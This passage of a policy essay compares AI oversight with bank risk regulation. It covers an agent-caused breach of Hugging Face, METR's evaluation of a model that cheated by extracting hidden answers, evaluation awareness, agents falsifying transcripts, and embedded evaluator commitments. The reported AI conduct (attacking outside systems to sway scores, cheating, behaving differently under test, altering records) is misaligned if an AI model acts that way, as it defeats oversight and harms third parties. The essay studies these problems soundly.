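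METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. For METR's own work on the Hugging Face breach, three people spent six days at OpenAI, and the agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's response and its planned fixes. METR learned a lot about the agents' behaviour, but because of these limits it could not judge whether OpenAI should have anticipated the attack.

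### Who chooses the test

Banks have an incentive to choose the risk model that gives the lowest estimate, and a developer has the same incentive when it chooses its own safety tests. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products than with the simpler setup OpenAI uses for research. Both rates may be accurate, but a developer that reported only the lower one would hide how dangerous its internal tests are.

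METR's June evaluation shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden answers. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
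|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

If a regulator had set a capability threshold of 40 hours, a working week, the model would have been below it by the first method and above it by the other two. The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest. In the Basel Committee's 2013 comparison, the highest capital requirement for the same portfolio was less than three times the lowest.

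METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published text. METR understood this as a check for confidential information, but cautioned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

An AI regulator could fix the scoring methods in advance and apply the limit to the highest score, much as the standardised approach in banking uses the highest of three results. This would overrate a model that cheats because it can't do the task otherwise, but developers could no longer choose the method and would have a reason to train models that don't cheat.

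### Models that recognise a test

An AI model might behave differently because it is being tested, whereas a portfolio doesn't change because a supervisor is measuring it. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation it was in, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the main limits of testing a finished model. Earlier, Apollo and OpenAI had jointly found that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave.

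Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of tasks, except those it recognises as tests, where it always behaves safely. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests makes the estimate more precise but no closer to 1%. If the next version recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.01% and the model appears ten times safer, though its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

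Knowing about a test can also make an AI behave worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew their work would be scored, and their attempt to influence the score led them to attack. A regulator therefore can't assume that test results always err in the same direction.

The records may also be unreliable because the AI may be able to alter them, whereas only people can falsify a bank's profit-and-loss figures. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, but a regulator would need to know which records a model can alter before relying on any of them.

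A regulator could adapt the attribution test by comparing how often a model misbehaves in tests with how often it misbehaves in ordinary internal use, where it has less reason to suspect a test. A large gap would show that the tests are unrepresentative, whatever the cause. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to examine models at OpenAI during training, in evaluations and in internal use. That work could supply the data for the comparison. The comparison would still miss a model that behaved well everywhere until it had an unusual opportunity to misbehave.

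Another way to reduce a developer's control is to have outsiders assess its tests instead of its models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the research group Transluce, describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank's model as well as its results.

### A fallback for developers without an acceptable risk model

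When a trading desk's risk model fails, the bank's supervisor moves the desk to a standard formula. An AI regulator would need an equivalent for developers whose risk estimates it doesn't trust, which might currently be all of them. A standard rule could set safeguards based on easily checked facts, such as how many agents run at once, whether they can connect to other systems and whether the developer has switched off its usual protections.

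A hacking test with thousands of unprotected agents would fall into the strictest class. The rule might require two separate barriers between the agents and the internet, a cap on the number of agents, and a halt whenever staff can't explain an alert. OpenAI has adopted some of these measures. Its staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. On 27 June they traced the alert to real activity by agents, so OpenAI's new rule would have stopped that test. The July attack came from later tests, but halting the June test might have led OpenAI to investigate before starting them.

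Fixed rules also go out of date, as the Basel Committee's old standardised approach did, and AI changes much faster than trading. If every developer follows the same list of safeguards, an attack that the list overlooks could work against all of them.

The harsher Basel backstop, which assumes the maximum possible loss, would forbid every advanced AI system, because nobody can prove that such a system couldn't cause human extinction. While a bank can reduce its maximum loss by holding a smaller position, an AI developer can only try to restrict what a system can reach, and OpenAI's agents were inside an environment that was supposed to restrict them in this way.

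A less extreme rule would set a minimum probability of failure, as the Basel rules do for defaults, instead of assuming certain disaster. Suppose an AI regulator required developers to assume at least a 10% chance that each barrier will fail in a given year. The chance of two barriers failing together would be 1% if they were independent, but 10% if one flaw could defeat both. The developer would then have to estimate the chance that an escaped system causes a catastrophe.

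| Chance that an escaped system causes a catastrophe | Two independent barriers | Two barriers with a shared flaw |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Unknown, so assumed certain | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

Under a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, a developer that could justify the first row would be allowed to proceed, and the other two rows would fail. The rule would forbid systems whose behaviour after an escape nobody can predict, which seems reasonable for a limit on catastrophe. Its weak point is the first column, because no test can safely show what a very capable system would do after escaping.

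The regulator also has to be willing to enforce the rule, and a government might hesitate to shut down one of its leading AI companies. The regulator could instead halt one activity at a time, much as bank supervisors can now withdraw a model from a single trading desk. OpenAI took similar steps in July. It first stopped the hacking test, then all training and use of the research model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. It decided case by case what could restart.

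### Competition and the promises of September 2026

Bank regulators delayed or relaxed the Basel reform partly because other countries had not yet applied it. A developer that promises to pause alone, as Anthropic did until it replaced its pause commitments in February 2026, faces the same pressure. If it stops and its rivals continue, it loses business and the world may be little safer. Regulators have an advantage over a single developer because they can bind every bank in their own country.

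In September, competition briefly had the opposite effect. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), they agreed to internal controls, internal teams to check those controls, outside auditors, and a committee of independent directors to act on the findings. The table shows what had followed by early December.

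| Promise | What had followed |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR began to receive employee-like access in October |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Agreements with four organisations in November, with narrower access |
| Outside auditors under the accord | Companies agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committees under the accord | Companies will aim for a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

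Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working with the company as evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators must be independent and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

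OpenAI named its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. The access is closer to a consultant's than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

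Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, similarly welcomed the choice of assessors and their planned work but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. That seems right. The Hugging Face breach shows why the missing access matters. An internal team had seen warning signs in May, but the people in charge of responding did not understand them. An evaluator who could talk freely to staff might have made the connection.

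The companies and evaluators also disagreed about publication. Anthropic's chief executive had said evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would control their own conclusions, though it would approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

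Apollo's terms are a sensible compromise because readers will at least know where the gaps are. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

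Another restriction under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent an AI version of one of the most useful exercises in bank supervision, in which many banks estimate the risk of the same portfolio. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be able to make some comparisons between them.

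The accord's deadlines come from a White House statement of 3 December, summarised in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January. But the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and if an auditor finds a serious failure, the company's own directors decide what to do about it. When a bank has too many exceptions, its regulator sets a higher capital requirement, whether or not the bank's directors agree.
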